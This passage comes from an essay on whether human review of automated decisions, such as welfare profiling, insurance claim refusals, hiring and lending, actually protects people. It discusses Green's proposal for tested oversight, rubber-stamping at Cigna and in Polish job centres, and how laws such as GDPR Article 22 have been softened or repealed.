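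Under Green's proposal, an agency that wanted people and software to work together would have to test the combination in experiments, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use it, and keep monitoring it afterwards. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the agency could use the system. Green's model for this is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

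This would put the burden of proof on the agency, which seems right given the evidence. Before the Polish government introduced its system in nearly 350 towns and cities, a trial in a few job centres might have shown that clerks changed fewer than 1% of profiles. But agencies would write the reports on their own systems, and a busy council might approve them as quickly as Cigna's doctors approved refusals. The proposal covers only government, so it would not apply to insurers or banks. Even a well-tested system gets some cases wrong, so the people affected would still need someone who can correct its mistakes. Green accepts this in principle, since he does not want algorithms to operate without human oversight.

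### What human review can still do

Review sometimes works. Green himself mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many errors by software that predicts which children the authorities will later remove from their homes. In a comparison of methods for finding job candidates, recruiters working alone produced lists that were fairer by gender than the software's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the software's suggestions first and then searched for more candidates themselves.

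The order of the steps matters in other work too. Green cites experiments in which people did better if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the software's suggestion. An employer could easily introduce this step, but would lose much of the time the software was supposed to save.

HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studied lending, considers human judgment indispensable above all in ambiguous cases, which suggests that reviewers should concentrate on those. A loan officer with ten hours to review 600 refusals has one minute for each, but if only 30 are ambiguous, she can spend 20 minutes on each of those. Under the British regulator's draft guidance, the other 570 would count as solely automated, because checking a sample is not enough. A bank that used its reviewers sensibly might therefore satisfy fewer rules than one that gave every file a minute. If software decides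 which cases are ambiguous, it may also miss the very applicants whose circumstances it assesses badly.

*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that organisations should continuously test whether human control is effective, because untested oversight may make things worse for the people affected. Green's position is similar in that he too would judge an oversight rule by its results, whereas most of the rules in force require only that a suitable person be involved.

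Another argument for human review, made by its supporters in Brazil's Congress, is that a person can be held responsible. A doctor can lose her licence, and regulators can ask her what she read before signing. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a medical director who only rubber-stamped the software's output would find it hard to comply with state law. Rubber-stamping could breach the law only because the law requires a doctor to decide.

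But responsibility is useful only if it falls on people who can change the outcome. Worry about blame made the Polish clerks less willing to correct the computer. At Cigna, the executives who designed the process and the lawyers who approved it had more influence over the refusals than the doctors who signed them. Green's proposal would hold people like those executives and lawyers responsible for the system, and a law could do that while still requiring a reviewer.

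Human involvement may also matter to the people being judged, even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate. Green cites research in which people found algorithmic decisions less fair than human ones and felt that being evaluated by an algorithm was dehumanising. He accepts that justice in individual cases requires human judgment when a decision raises ethical questions or depends on context. A woman who is refused a loan may want to explain her situation to someone who can understand it, whether or not the answer changes. We cannot learn how much this matters from experiments that measure only accuracy or bias.

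This argument supports giving people a hearing, but not merely having a human sign the decision. According to the former employees, the doctor who signed the letter to the patient with the vitamin deficiency would not have opened his file. If human review only creates the impression that someone considered the case, openly automating the decision would treat the patient with more respect.

### Removing a hollow requirement

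When reviewers only click through decisions, softening the requirement may do little harm, and safeguards like Britain's could even leave some people better off. But courts and regulators can still enforce the requirement later, even if reviewers have been treating it as a formality, and a legislature will miss this if it looks only at what reviewers currently achieve. The Amsterdam appeal court could reject Uber's reviews as largely symbolic only because the law still gave a real review legal consequences. Cigna's members likewise had a rule to cite in court. Cigna's experience also suggests that enforcement could save some patients from a refusal even if doctors judged claims no better than software, because refusals would become expensive again.

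Token compliance may also make a requirement for human review easier to repeal. Organisations save money by reducing review to a click, critics observe that the click protects nobody, and the legislature then repeals a rule that might have worked if enforced. In that case, the organisations that avoided real review would also benefit from the repeal.

The account is plausible, but no study seems to have tested it. The closest evidence is a footnote in which Green says some regulators stopped calling for restrictions on solely automated decisions because rubber-stamping is so easy. His only example, Canada's privacy commissioner, is ambiguous because a regulator can also drop the word "solely" to make a rule broader, as the EU did in its rule on suspending platform workers.

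Two of the clearest cases of softening are hard to explain by hollow compliance. In Brazil, the president removed the human reviewer before anyone had to comply with the law, so it cannot have been the cause there. In Britain, the taskforce that recommended deleting Article 22 complained that human review was costly and impractical, which is nearly the opposite of calling it an empty formality. But politicians' stated reasons are not always their real ones, and a rule that visibly protected people might have had more defenders.

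A proper test would compare places with similar rules but different levels of compliance, to see whether the rules with the most perfunctory reviews were repealed first. Researchers would need to measure compliance before any repeal, which is difficult when employers decide for themselves whether the rule applies to them, as they do under New York's hiring law.
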